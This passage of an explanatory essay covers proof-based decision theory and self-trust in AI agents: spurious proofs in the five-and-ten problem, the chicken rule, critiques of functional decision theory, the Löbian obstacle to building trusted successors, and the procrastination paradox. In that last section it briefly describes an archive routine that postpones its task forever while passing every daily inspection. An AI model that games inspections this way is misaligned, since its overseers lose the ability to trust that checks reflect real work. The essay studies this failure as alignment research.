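These theorems are easy to prove because the world program runs the agent in two obvious places. A commenter pointed out that a simpler agent could replace both runs with "one box", calculate the payout, do the same with "both boxes", and compare. The essay's author agreed that his agent adds little in this case. His agent has an advantage when the world contains a differently written program that always gives the same answer as the agent. The simpler agent would miss that program, but his agent searches for proofs and could prove that the program's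 answer always matches its own.

Surprisingly, the agent can safely reason about an answer it does not give. Its program has only one answer, so one of the two theorems starts from a mathematical falsehood, and everything follows from a falsehood. But if the system is consistent, the agent never finds a proof that taking both boxes would pay a billion dollars. Suppose it did. A billion would be the largest payout it had found, so it would take both boxes and receive $1,000. The system would then have proved that the payout is a billion, and it could also prove by calculation that the payout is $1,000, so it would be inconsistent.

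One reader wondered why the agent could not use this argument itself to prove that it takes one box. It would then know that "both boxes" is false, and from that it could derive the billion. According to the discussion, the agent cannot do this because the argument assumes the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the system cannot prove its own consistency. The agent could also try to prove what it does by tracing its own run step by step, but the trace would have to cover the whole search, so it would be longer than any proof the agent examines.

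So the limit on self-trust helps this agent. It can compare its options only because it cannot prove which of them it will choose.

### The five-and-ten problem

A slightly different proof-searching agent goes badly wrong on a much easier problem. A $5 note and a $10 note are on a table, and the agent may take one of them. Write A for the note it takes and U for the money it ends up with. The world program says only that U = A. The agent's program is:

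1. Search every proof up to some maximum length for a theorem of the form "if A = 5 then U = *x*, and if A = 10 then U = *y*", where *x* is larger than *y*.
2. If there is one, take the $5.
3. Otherwise take the $10.

The program takes the $10 unless it can prove that the $5 is better. If the limit on the length of proofs is high enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5, even though the rule looks sensible and we would expect the program never to find one.

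The proof it finds is a proof of this sentence:

> P: if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0.

The second half looks plainly false, since the $10 note is worth $10. To see how the system proves P anyway, suppose that P has a proof that the search can reach:

1. The agent finds that proof, or another one that favours the $5. Either way it takes the $5, so A = 5.
2. Since U = A, U = 5. The first half of P is therefore true.
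3. Since A = 5, "A = 10" is false. The second half of P is therefore true as well, like any "if" statement with a false first half.
4. So P is true.

These steps use only the text of the two programs, so the system can carry them out itself. It therefore proves □P → P. By Löb's theorem, it then proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. (Strictly, □P has to mean "P has a proof short enough for the search to reach". Versions of Löb's theorem exist for proofs of limited length, which is why the limit has to be high enough.)

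The agent has made no logical mistake. P is true, because the agent doesn't take the $10. The system can also prove that if A = 10 then U = 10, and this doesn't contradict P. Together, the two statements imply only that A is not 10, which is correct. A proof like this is called a *spurious proof*. It is valid, but it makes an action look bad only because the agent does not take that action. Further thought won't help the agent, because every new fact it proves will be consistent with its taking the $5.

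The order of the search determines the result. This agent looks through all the proofs that favour the $5 before it considers anything else. Suppose we rewrite it to look first for a proof that the $10 is better. It quickly proves that the $5 note yields $5 and the $10 note yields $10, so it takes the $10, and P is now false. The argument for P fails at its first step, because finding a proof of P no longer makes the agent take the $5.

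Changing the order does not solve the problem in general. Suppose the world pays $10 for the $5 note and $5 for the $10 note. The rewritten agent looks first for proofs that the $10 note is better, so the same argument applies with the notes exchanged. It takes the $10 note and gets only $5. An agent that acts on the first comparison it proves will do well only if it finds the genuine proof before the spurious one, which depends on the order in which its programmer listed the proofs.

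In the discussion under Demski and Garrabrant's forum post *Decision Theory* (2018), a reader asked what we can't formalise about human decisions, since any person would take the $10. Demski replied that people may have equally absurd beliefs about the option they reject. Someone who knows she will take the $10 might be able to imagine taking the $5 only if she had gone blind. That belief does no harm, because the $10 is the right choice. The agent's absurd belief is about the $10, so it takes the $5.

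### Two repairs

The agent in the 2010 essay already contains one repair. It collects every theorem up to the limit, rather than stopping at the first comparison, and acts on the one with the largest payout. In the five-and-ten problem, it quickly proves that if A = 10 then U = 10. Suppose it also proved, spuriously, that if A = 10 then U = 0. Together, the two theorems would imply that A is not 10, from which the agent could prove that if A = 10 then U = 1,000,000. With that as the largest payout on its list, it would take the $10 and make the system inconsistent. A consistent system therefore never proves the spurious theorem, and the agent takes the $10.

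This argument works only if the agent can find the honest proof of "if A = 10 then U = 10". If the world is so complicated that this proof is too long, the agent might find only a shorter, spurious proof about taking that note. The search also has to be long enough to derive the million payout from the contradiction. A commenter on the essay noted that the argument guarantees only the payout for the action the agent takes, not that the other theorem describes what would really have happened. The essay's author also warns that the method works only for an agent's reasoning about itself, and would fail badly if one agent used it to reason about another.

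A second repair, called the *chicken rule* or playing chicken with the universe, makes the agent deliberately unpredictable to itself. Before it compares its options, the agent looks for a proof of what it will do, and if it finds one, it does something else. If the system proved that A = 5, the agent would take the $10. The system could prove that too, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore never proves which note the agent takes.

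The rule also blocks the proof of P. If P had a proof, the system could combine it with "if A = 10 then U = 10" to prove that A is not 10, and so that A = 5. The chicken rule would then make the agent take the $10, and P would be false. Löb's theorem can no longer be used to prove P, because that argument needed a proof of P to make P true. In effect, the rule builds the weak thesis into the agent, which can never be certain that it won't take an option.

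Another commenter found the rule baffling because he did not see how a program could take the $5 if an accurate analysis showed that it would take the $10. He thought the agent needed a better way to analyse itself. Vladimir Nesov answered that a program's author can make it respond to a prediction in any way, including by doing the opposite. If it does the opposite, no analysis can give it a correct prediction to respond to. The agent never acts against a correct proof, because the rule ensures that no such proof exists.

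Scott Garrabrant pointed out that the chicken rule can fail when the proof search is limited. The rule was designed for an ideal system that is *deductively closed*, meaning that it has proved everything that follows from the statements it has proved. A real search examines only some proofs, so it might miss "I take the $5" but find "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2". The chicken rule checks only for the first statement, so it would not trigger, and the agent could use the second to complete the spurious proof. Searching longer for proofs about the agent's own action than for anything else would help, but only if the programmer knows how much longer is enough.

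An agent that ignores proofs about its own action, instead of using the chicken rule, can still learn the same thing from proofs about a twin. In Garrabrant's example, the agent and a twin with the same source code each choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent can prove that they will choose alike, so the $10 looks better. But by a Löbian argument it can also prove that its twin takes the $5, in which case taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. If the agent falls back on the $5 when its proofs conflict, so does the twin, which completes the Löbian argument.

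Either repair can also fail if the larger agent correctly sees from outside that the smaller agent takes the $10, and adds "you take the $10" to its axioms. An agent with the chicken rule can now prove what it will do, so it takes the $5. An agent that acts on its best theorem can now prove that it doesn't take the $5, and therefore that taking the $5 would pay a million dollars, so it takes the $5 too. In both cases, adding the true statement makes it false. A premise about how many of the archive routine's verdicts are true is less dangerous, provided that the routine can't use it to prove what it will do.

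### Functional decision theory and the agent that is certain of its theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed *functional decision theory* for problems like Newcomb's. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function, which the agent, its copies and any good predictor all calculate. The agent compares what would happen under each possible output of that function.

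*On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, gives the main points of his referee report for a philosophy journal on a paper proposing functional decision theory. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He illustrates the theory with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and you can see $1,000 in the first and $1 million in the second. Under causal decision theory, you should take both. Under functional decision theory, you should leave the $1,000, because if following the theory meant taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the second box empty.

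Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares assume the agent is certain that she follows functional decision theory, and that she stays certain whatever she supposes the theory recommends. He guesses that they have a reason for this but says they don't give it. He suggests that the agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. This is an ordinary supposition that might be true or false, and she can make it without knowing which theory she follows.

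The theory would need the assumption because an agent can learn about her own act by supposing that a function has a different output only if she knows that her act is the output of that function. A program with its own source code can know that the code, as written, computes the function. A person has nothing comparable to consult, and may be wrong about which theory, if any, she follows.

His other main objection is about the supposition itself. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and describe the question of how to do it as open. Schwarz sees three difficulties:

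- When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the theory recommended two boxes, the second box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars, and a round square.
- After supposing the falsehood, the agent should still be certain of elementary arithmetic. But arithmetic implies that the supposition is false, so her beliefs no longer obey the probability axioms. The theorems that justify maximizing expected utility assume that they do.
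- Nobody has said what else the agent should hold fixed. If she supposes a different output for this problem, does the theory's output for other problems change as well? If so, it might recommend an act here because of its advantages somewhere else.

The defenders who replied under Schwarz's post mostly answered a different complaint, that the theory gives bad advice. In one of his examples, paying a blackmailer $1 would save you from ruin, but the theory tells you to refuse because people who refuse are less likely to face blackmail. A commenter argued that an agent who follows the theory never faces this choice if the blackmailer's predictions are perfect, and rarely faces it if they are imperfect. Schwarz replied that he meant the imperfect case, in which the agent sometimes does face it. In 2020, a reader passed on another defender's argument that the person facing the blackmailer might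 exist only as a hypothetical in someone's prediction. Schwarz was sure that he was not hypothetical, and saw no argument for why the possibility should matter.

Neither reply provides the missing theory of impossible suppositions. The 2010 essay offers a better reply, at least for agents that rely on proof. The difference between what is mathematically true and what is provable helps the proof-searching agent, although Schwarz says that it won't help. "My program answers 'both boxes'" is false, so everything follows from it, but the agent can't prove that it is false. The agent can therefore draw the ordinary conclusions from the supposition without concluding that it would receive a billion dollars.

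Functional decision theory uses probabilities rather than proofs, and probabilities don't provide the same protection. A commenter on the essay imagined an agent that relies on a separate module for its probabilities about mathematics. In its world, the payout is 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The module assigns 99% probability to both "if I take action 1, the payout is 1" and "if I take action 2, the payout is 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first because the agent never takes action 1. A larger agent that checked only whether the module's conclusions were true would therefore find no errors and call it perfectly reliable.

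## How a larger agent can vouch for the agent it builds

When a larger agent is deciding whether to build a sub-agent, it can examine only the sub-agent's program, because the sub-agent has not yet reached any conclusions to check. Between 2013 and 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and visitors to its workshops studied what an agent that acts only on what it can prove could establish about such a program before running it.

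### Judging a program by how it works

The larger agent could try to work out everything the sub-agent will do and approve each action, but then it would have done the sub-agent's work itself. People don't usually do this with the machines they build. IBM's programmers could not predict the moves of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. As the online article *Vingean reflection* explains, they knew how it searched through possible games, which gave them good reason to believe it was trying to win and would be good at it.

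Fallenstein and Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent could have similar confidence in a successor far more intelligent than itself. They start from the *Vingean principle*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge: an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor (summarised in MIRI's *New report*, 2015). Expected utility theory is poorly suited to studying this situation because its ideal agent is logically omniscient. Such an agent already knows the output of every program it might run, so no successor could be smarter. Fallenstein and Soares instead study agents that reason by formal proof. They doubt that any real system will act on proofs alone, but they think proof is the best available formal model of reasoning about a successor in general terms.

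### The Löbian obstacle

The basic model comes from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. They call an agent *tiling* if it approves the construction of agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern can repeat like tiles on a floor. They asked whether an agent that acts only on proofs can tile.

Take the archive again. Its manager reasons in a formal system T and has a goal G, that no file is ever lost. It follows one rule, the *action criterion*: take an action only after proving in T that if you take it, then G. The manager wants to build a checking routine that reasons in T and follows the same rule for the same goal. Write D(*b*) for "the routine does *b*", and □ for provability in T. From the routine's source code, the manager can prove

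1. for every *b*: D(*b*) → □(D(*b*) → G).

In words, the routine does only what it has proved to be safe. But the manager's own rule requires it to prove that if it builds the routine, then G. To get there from line 1, it needs

2. for every *b*: □(D(*b*) → G) → (D(*b*) → G).

This means that whatever the routine proves safe is safe. The routine will take some action, since doing nothing counts as one. By line 1 it will have proved that this action leads to G, and by line 2 the proof is right, so G holds.

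Line 2 is the soundness principle □P → P, with "if the routine does *b*, then G" in place of P. By Löb's theorem, T proves line 2 for a particular *b* only if T already proves that if the routine does *b*, then G. The manager would need such a proof for every action the routine could take, including "delete every original without looking at the copies". It can't dismiss that action by proving that the routine will never find a proof in its favour, because a consistent system cannot prove, of any statement, that it will never prove it. If somebody adds line 2 to T as an axiom, then by Löb's theorem T proves that every possible action is safe.

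This is the *Löbian obstacle*. The manager would delete a file itself if it had a proof in T, and it knows that the routine will delete a file only if it has such a proof. Yet the manager cannot approve the routine, because it does not yet have the proofs.

An agent faces the obstacle even if it never changes its own program. The classic model AIXI assumes that its later selves will keep choosing well. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, drop that assumption and treat an agent's later self as part of the world. The agent then has to justify keeping the same program for another minute, as it would any other choice.

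They also show that the obstacle remains even when the agent need not be certain of achieving its goal. In their model the agent has a *fallback*, a default action for each situation, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component, the *suggester*, proposes another action, with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggestion if the proof is valid; otherwise it uses the fallback. The design is close to Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

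Suppose the manager's fallback is to keep every original, with an expected utility of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The suggester proposes building a checking routine of the same design. There is a 1% chance that something damages the routine before it makes a choice, which would leave an expected utility of 0.2. Otherwise the routine runs normally, and it would achieve 0.8 if it only ever used its own fallback. The expected utility of building it and relying only on that fallback is therefore 0.01 · 0.2 + 0.99 · 0.8 = 0.794, which is better than 0.7. So the manager should build the routine, provided it can prove that the routine never does worse than its own fallback.

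In each situation, the routine either uses its fallback or does something it has proved to be at least as good. To prove that the routine does at least as well as its fallback, the manager has to infer that an action is at least as good from the fact that the routine proved it, which again takes soundness. If T could prove the soundness needed here, Löb's theorem would give a proof that every action is at least as good as the fallback, so the fallback would be the worst possible policy.

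### Each generation weaker than the last

The manager can trust a routine that reasons in a weaker system, such as one earlier in a series like Feferman's. This time, let T₀ be standard set theory, and let each later system add as axioms that whatever the previous system proves is true. Fallenstein and Soares point out that all these systems are consistent if a certain very large infinite set exists, which is a fairly modest assumption to add to set theory.

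Now suppose that three agents run the archive, and all of them want to keep the files safe:

- The manager reasons in T₂. It can prove that T₁ is sound, so it builds a supervisor that reasons in T₁.
- The supervisor can prove that T₀ is sound, so it builds a checker that reasons in T₀.
- The checker cannot prove that T₀ is sound, so it cannot approve another checker, even an exact copy of itself to replace a worn-out machine.

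The checker could in turn build an agent that reasons in Peano Arithmetic, because set theory proves Peano Arithmetic sound. But that agent would lack nearly all of set theory, and it would soon be in the same position.

As long as T₂ is sound, none of these agents is more likely than the others to prove something false, but the weaker ones prove less. For most of the archive's work the difference may never matter, since checking a compressed file takes no exotic mathematics. It matters when an agent builds a successor, because each successor can be followed by one fewer generation than the agent that built it. Fallenstein and Soares note that an agent that starts at T₇ can rewrite itself only seven times by this argument. Starting at a higher level only delays the end of the sequence. An agent that started at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and used up one level every second would reach T₀ in less than twelve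 days.

An agent could also start from the system that combines T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. It could then build a successor at any of these levels, however high, but the countdown from the level it chose would be finite. Starting from a higher infinite level gives the agent more freedom, but every countdown still ends, because no sequence of levels can go down forever.

### The procrastination paradox

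It is tempting to think that Löb's theorem is a technicality about formal proof, and that an agent with any sense would just trust successors that reason as it does. Fallenstein and Soares have an example of what goes wrong. An agent wants a button to be pressed, and it does not care when. It can press the button now, or it can wait, in which case it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later, with the same program. It reasons:

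> Suppose I wait. Next time, I will either press the button or have found a good argument that it will still get pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I can wait.

Every later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. Each delay seems reasonable, and the paradox requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning and that there always be another successor. If there were a last moment for pressing the button, the agent at that moment would have no successor to leave it to and would press it.

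The example fits the fallback model exactly. Pressing the button is the fallback and is worth 1. Waiting is worth as much as the agent's next choice. An agent that trusts its own system can prove that its next choice will be at least as good as its fallback, so waiting is also worth at least 1 and the agent may wait. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot prove this, so it falls back on pressing the button.

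So the Löbian obstacle sometimes protects an agent. Fallenstein and Soares describe it as set theory's solution to the procrastination paradox, and they warn that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. This test is demanding because an agent that puts off its task forever never does anything that looks unsafe. An archive routine with the goal "compress every file eventually" could pass every daily inspection without ever compressing a file.

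### Chains that never run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite series of systems in which each one proves the next one sound. No system proves its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not make any of them inconsistent. An agent can build a successor, which can build another, and the series never reaches a bottom level.

These systems also prove false statements. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that if the systems in any series of this kind include Peano Arithmetic, they can be true only of *nonstandard* numbers. A nonstandard model of arithmetic contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra "numbers" larger than all of these. The system cannot rule out the extra numbers, because no single statement in it picks out the ordinary ones.

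In the button example, suppose each agent in an endless chain leaves the button to the next, having proved that somebody will press it at some time *t*. Nobody presses it at time 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number. The statement that somebody presses it can still be true in a nonstandard model, where *t* is one of the extra numbers. But the agents will never reach that time, even though the system's rules allow them to wait for it.

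Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a repair that he and Paul Christiano worked out around a MIRI workshop in December 2013. They asked for less trust. In their series, each system proves only that the next is consistent, and every system is sound. The system Tₙ (a different series from the one above) is Peano Arithmetic plus one axiom:

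> If *n* is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular *n*, a calculation can confirm that *n* is not such a code number, assuming that set theory is consistent. So each Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. But Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that no *n* is such a code number, since it cannot prove that set theory is consistent. The systems therefore never get a general statement of trust that would cover themselves.

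A neat argument shows that T₀ is consistent if set theory is:

1. Suppose that set theory is inconsistent. Then some smallest number *n* codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ has a false condition, so it adds nothing, and Tₙ is just Peano Arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ is Peano Arithmetic plus the statement that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, and so on up to T₀. Set theory can prove that all the systems in a finite stack like this are consistent.
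2. Set theory can carry out step 1 itself, so it proves "if set theory is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". This is the same as "if T₀ is inconsistent, then set theory is consistent".
3. Now suppose that T₀ really were inconsistent. Set theory could confirm this by checking the contradiction, so by step 2 it would prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, it would then be inconsistent.

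The later systems are consistent too. If Tₙ₊₁ proved a contradiction, Tₙ could verify that proof by calculation. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent as well, and so would every earlier system back to T₀. Since each extra axiom only asserts the consistency of a system that is in fact consistent, all the systems are sound.

Each system in this series still proves slightly less than the one before. But Fallenstein shows that beyond some point they all have the same strength by a standard measure in logic, so an agent can start there and continue for any number of generations without serious loss.

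This approach works only for certain goals because, as in Hilbert's plan, consistency rules out a false theorem only if a calculation would expose it. "No file is ever lost" qualifies if a program could compute the state of the archive at each moment, since the calculation would reveal any loss. Fallenstein's own example is "do not destroy the world". The goal that somebody eventually presses the button does not qualify. If nobody ever presses it, no calculation up to any particular day will reveal this, because somebody might still press it the next day.

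An agent could often meet a goal of this restricted kind by doing nothing. Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that want to achieve things, provided those agents give less weight to the future. Suppose that pressing the button is worth 1 today, 1/2 tomorrow, 1/4 the day after, and so on. A consistent system cannot prove that waiting forever is at least as good as pressing today, because a short calculation refutes that claim. After two days without a press, the remaining days could add at most 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2, which is less than 1. Comparisons between discounted totals therefore have the required form, and an agent that maximises such a total can approve an unlimited series of rewrites. An agent that cares as much about a distant century as about this one does not have a total of that kind.

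Other work relies on stronger assumptions about infinite sets. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built a principle of the form "if P is provable, then P" inside HOL4, a program for constructing proofs that checks every step. The logic of HOL4 cannot prove itself consistent, so the principle needs assumptions from outside it. They also extend the principle with *model polymorphism*, a technique meant for verifying systems that replace themselves. This extension assumes an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinite sets so big that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. HOL4 cannot check this assumption, although it can check every step of the proofs that rely on it.

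### An assistant that only thinks

In *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver began with a simpler case, in which only the larger agent acts. Suppose that the archive manager may delete an original once it has established A, the statement that the copy is good. To save time, it builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the same system and reports when it finds one. If the assistant reports that it has proved A, may the manager delete the original?

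It may not, because it knows only that A is provable, and without soundness it can't conclude that A is true. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it already knows the check will succeed. Weaver calls this the paradox of *naturalistic trust*. The manager can have the same problem with itself. It might find a short proof that a proof of A exists, while the proof of A itself is too long for any computer to write out.

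Weaver shows that letting the manager act on □A as well as on A, which seems to solve both cases, does not go far enough. The manager might prove "either A, or A is provable" without being able to prove either half, and it can act only if it proves one of the halves.

A harder case arises when the manager needs a general statement, such as "every copy is good", but can prove only that, for each copy, there is a proof that it is good. No consistent system that includes Peano Arithmetic can always infer the general statement from this. For any number *g*, if the statement "*g* does not code a proof of 0 = 1" is true, a calculation proves it. If it is false, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including that statement. The system can therefore prove that every such statement is provable. If it could then conclude that they are all true, it would prove its own consistency, which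 Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for a consistent system of this kind.

Deleting every "it is provable that" from a theorem before acting on it is no better. Peano Arithmetic proves that if it is provable that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then it is provable that 0 = 1. Deleting the phrase in both places leaves "if Peano Arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

Weaver's solution replaces truth with *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it, whether or not anybody has written that justification as a formal proof. Write ■A for "A is assertible". Two of the rules matter most here:

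- From A, the system may conclude ■A. If you have a perfect justification for something, you can recognise it as one.
- The system does not contain the principle ■A → A. Accepting it would mean vouching for all justifications at once, including any that rely on the principle itself.

The system must also give up the classical law that every statement is either true or not true, at least for statements about assertibility. Suppose a sentence L means "L is not assertible". If L held, it would be assertible by the first rule and not assertible by its own meaning, so the system proves that L is false. With these limits, the reasoning stops there, whereas in ordinary logic with ■A → A it would continue to a contradiction.

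Weaver then adds an axiom that the system's other axioms are assertible. That axiom is assertible too, by the first rule, and the rules of deduction never lead from assertible statements to one that isn't. The system can therefore show, by going through a proof line by line, that everything it proves is assertible. It can also show that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's or Löb's theorem, because the system can't infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is assertible.

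The manager doesn't need that step if we also change its rule for acting. Under Weaver's *box rule*, ■A allows any action that A would allow. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the manager concludes ■A and deletes the original. The same method handles the other cases because assertibility, unlike provability, passes from each instance to the general statement, and from "A or ■A" to ■A.

Weaver's work offers some reassurance that acting on ■A is safe. He proves that if the arithmetic he started from is sound, his system never proves a false statement of arithmetic or proves that such a statement is assertible. But this proof is made from outside the system, so the manager cannot use it to show that ■A implies A. The manager acts on the box rule because its designer put the rule there.

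Weaver finds it much harder to approve an assistant that acts for itself than one that only reports. When the assistant only reports, the manager considers one judgement at a time, and each is a proof of a particular statement that the manager already wanted to establish. When the assistant acts, the manager has to approve in advance every judgement it might ever make. Weaver's simplest advice is to forbid the second agent to act. A machine that rewrites itself could follow the same advice by protecting some parts of its code from change. This causes delay, because the archive manager has to carry out every deletion itself, and the assistant saves it only the work of finding proofs.

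The box rule does not extend to acting, because the manager could not then vouch for an assistant that uses the same standard. Suppose the manager needs to prove only ■G, that success is assertible, before it acts. If its assistant does the same, the manager can prove only that the assistant will have established ■G, and therefore that ■G is assertible. This is ■■G, one level more than the manager's standard, and each further generation adds another level.

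Weaver lets the standard for acting vary from agent to agent. The first agent acts if it can prove ■…■G with κ₁ levels, the second needs κ₂ levels, and so on, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and the series never ends. The first agent proves that the second will act only when it has proved ■…■G with κ₂ levels, so the result is assertible with κ₂ + 1 levels, the κ₁ levels the first agent needs. The first agent may therefore activate the second, and all the agents reason in the same system.

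Any finite list of these equations has a solution, so the whole series is consistent. But no ordinary numbers satisfy the whole series, because a whole number can go down by 1 only finitely many times before reaching 0. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as a very large, unspecified number, and he admits that the solution is nonstandard. He notes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's constructions have a similarly nonstandard character, which he thinks is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes. Fallenstein's sound series fits that judgement, since it changes the problem by limiting the goals.

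Weaver's chain also does not solve the procrastination paradox. The argument allows each agent to do nothing except activate the next one. If they all do this, G never happens, even though every agent has followed its rule.

### Does the obstacle depend on proof?

Fallenstein and Soares accept that few people would build an agent that acts only on formal proofs, but they expect a self-improving system to use something like proof when it needs to be very sure of its successor. The successor's source code is a mathematical object, so logic is better suited to reasoning about it than about the weather or a hard drive.

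They also point out that probabilities do not automatically remove the danger. Christiano and others designed a logic that assigns probabilities to statements, partly to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but it suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. The forum discussion *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same problem with *reflective oracles*, imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. According to the discussion, one can build agents that do press the button, but they lack the trust in their successors that made these approaches attractive. One suggestion is to use discounted goals, which also helped in the proof-based version.

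Demski credits Armstrong with noticing, also in 2013, that Löb's obstacle does not apply to an agent that reasons probabilistically, although Armstrong did not show that such an agent would tile. Such an agent's confidence in its successors can still fall with each generation. If each sound agent has a 99.9% chance of building a sound successor, the chance that the whole line is still sound is about 99% after ten generations and about 37% after a thousand.

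## Whether a sub-agent may accept its own reliability without proof

Once the archive manager switches on its checking routine, the routine has to judge copies, regardless of what the manager could prove about it beforehand. Each time it finds a copy good, it must either rely on that finding or keep the original. What it can rely on depends on what the manager wrote into its program.

### Three ways to hand over trust

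The manager could give the routine any of the following:

- *Rules alone.* The routine has the rule "if you have proved a copy good, delete the original", and it accepts no statement about its own reliability.
- *Trust in an earlier system.* The routine has an extra axiom, that everything some weaker or earlier system proves is true.
- *Trust in its whole present system.* The extra axiom is that everything the routine's own system proves is true, and "its own system" includes this axiom.

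Rules alone cannot make the routine inconsistent, because they add no statements to its system. When it deletes files, the routine behaves as it would if it believed in its proofs. The two cases differ when it needs a conclusion about proofs it has not seen, such as when deciding whether to approve a copy of itself as a replacement. Weaver's box rule is a bare rule of this kind.

Trust in an earlier system is safe if that system is sound. Call the system T, and let T⁺ be T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true. If T is sound, the new axiom is true, so T⁺ is also sound and therefore consistent. Using T⁺, the routine can rely on every proof in T, including those in last month's log that it has not reread, but not on proofs that use the new axiom.

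T⁺ can be inconsistent even if T is consistent. Suppose T is Peano Arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent". T is consistent, since otherwise Peano Arithmetic could prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. T proves that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent, and therefore that T, which contains it, is inconsistent too. T⁺ proves this as well, but its axiom that everything T proves is true also lets it prove that T is consistent. T⁺ therefore contradicts itself and so proves everything. A manager that adds such an axiom has to be right that T is sound.

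The manager can make the axiom refer to the whole system, including the axiom itself, with the same trick that lets a program contain its own text. By Löb's theorem, the new system then proves every statement, true or false. The manager may have been right that everything the routine proved before was true, but adding that statement as an axiom changes the system it refers to, and the statement is false of the new system. Weakening the axiom to "this system, including this axiom, is consistent" also fails, because the system then proves its own consistency and so, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is inconsistent.

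These theorems do not rule out some useful premises. One is "My processor carries out my program as written", which is a claim about a machine. From it, the routine can conclude that what looks like a proof in its memory is one, but not that the axioms are true. Löb's theorem also does not rule out an estimate that 99.9% of the routine's verdicts are true. (It does apply to an exact claim that at least 99.9% of a batch of fewer than 1,000 verdicts are true, since that would mean none of them was false.) Logic allows the routine to accept either premise, but the routine may still have no good reason to.

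### Why some trust is unavoidable

In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He does not yet accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles tells him that if the first two statements are true, the third must be true. The Tortoise lets Achilles add this as a premise, then asks why he should accept the conclusion now. Achilles needs a further premise, that if all three premises are true then so is the conclusion, and the list of premises never ends.

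The Tortoise lacks the habit of drawing the conclusion, and nothing Achilles writes in his notebook will give it that habit. The archive routine would be just as stuck if it had to accept "this rule is reliable" before applying any rule, because it would need another rule to get from that statement to an action. Every working agent therefore uses some rules without first accepting that they are reliable.

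An agent that checks its own reliability faces a similar regress. In the comments under Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory*, Abe Dillon argued that an agent must trust its own operation to some extent. If it tries to model all the ways it could malfunction, it should also model how a malfunction might distort that model, and so on. dxu granted this but thought it missed the problem with AIXI, the theoretical agent they were discussing. AIXI would let its hardware be destroyed for a tiny increase in reward. People malfunction too, but they know that they can die, and they take precautions.

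The two points are compatible. An agent in the middle of a calculation cannot check from outside whether the calculation is going well. But whether a hammer would damage its processor is an ordinary question about the world, so the regress does not justify ignoring the hammer.

The regress shows that the routine must use some reasoning that it has not checked, which rules alone already allow. It doesn't show that the routine may *believe* its reasoning is reliable, let alone estimate how reliable it is.

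### Entitlement without evidence

The philosopher Crispin Wright has tried to supply that further step, starting with his half of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004). He begins with a sceptical argument. If you measure your desk and get 1.75 metres, your evidence for that length is no stronger than your grounds for thinking that the tape was accurate and you read it carefully. Similarly, if you test whether you are dreaming, your evidence that you are not is no stronger than your grounds for thinking that you really carried out the test and didn't dream it. So you would already need to have settled whether you were dreaming.

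Wright accepts that you cannot get evidence that you are awake, but he thinks there is a kind of right to assume something that doesn't come from evidence. He calls it *entitlement*. The sceptic's conclusion, that you have no right to assume you are awake, follows only if evidence is the only thing that could give you one. *On Epistemic Entitlement II* (Wright 2014) describes entitlement as a ground for accepting a claim, where the ground is neither evidence nor a cognitive achievement such as seeing or remembering that the claim is true.

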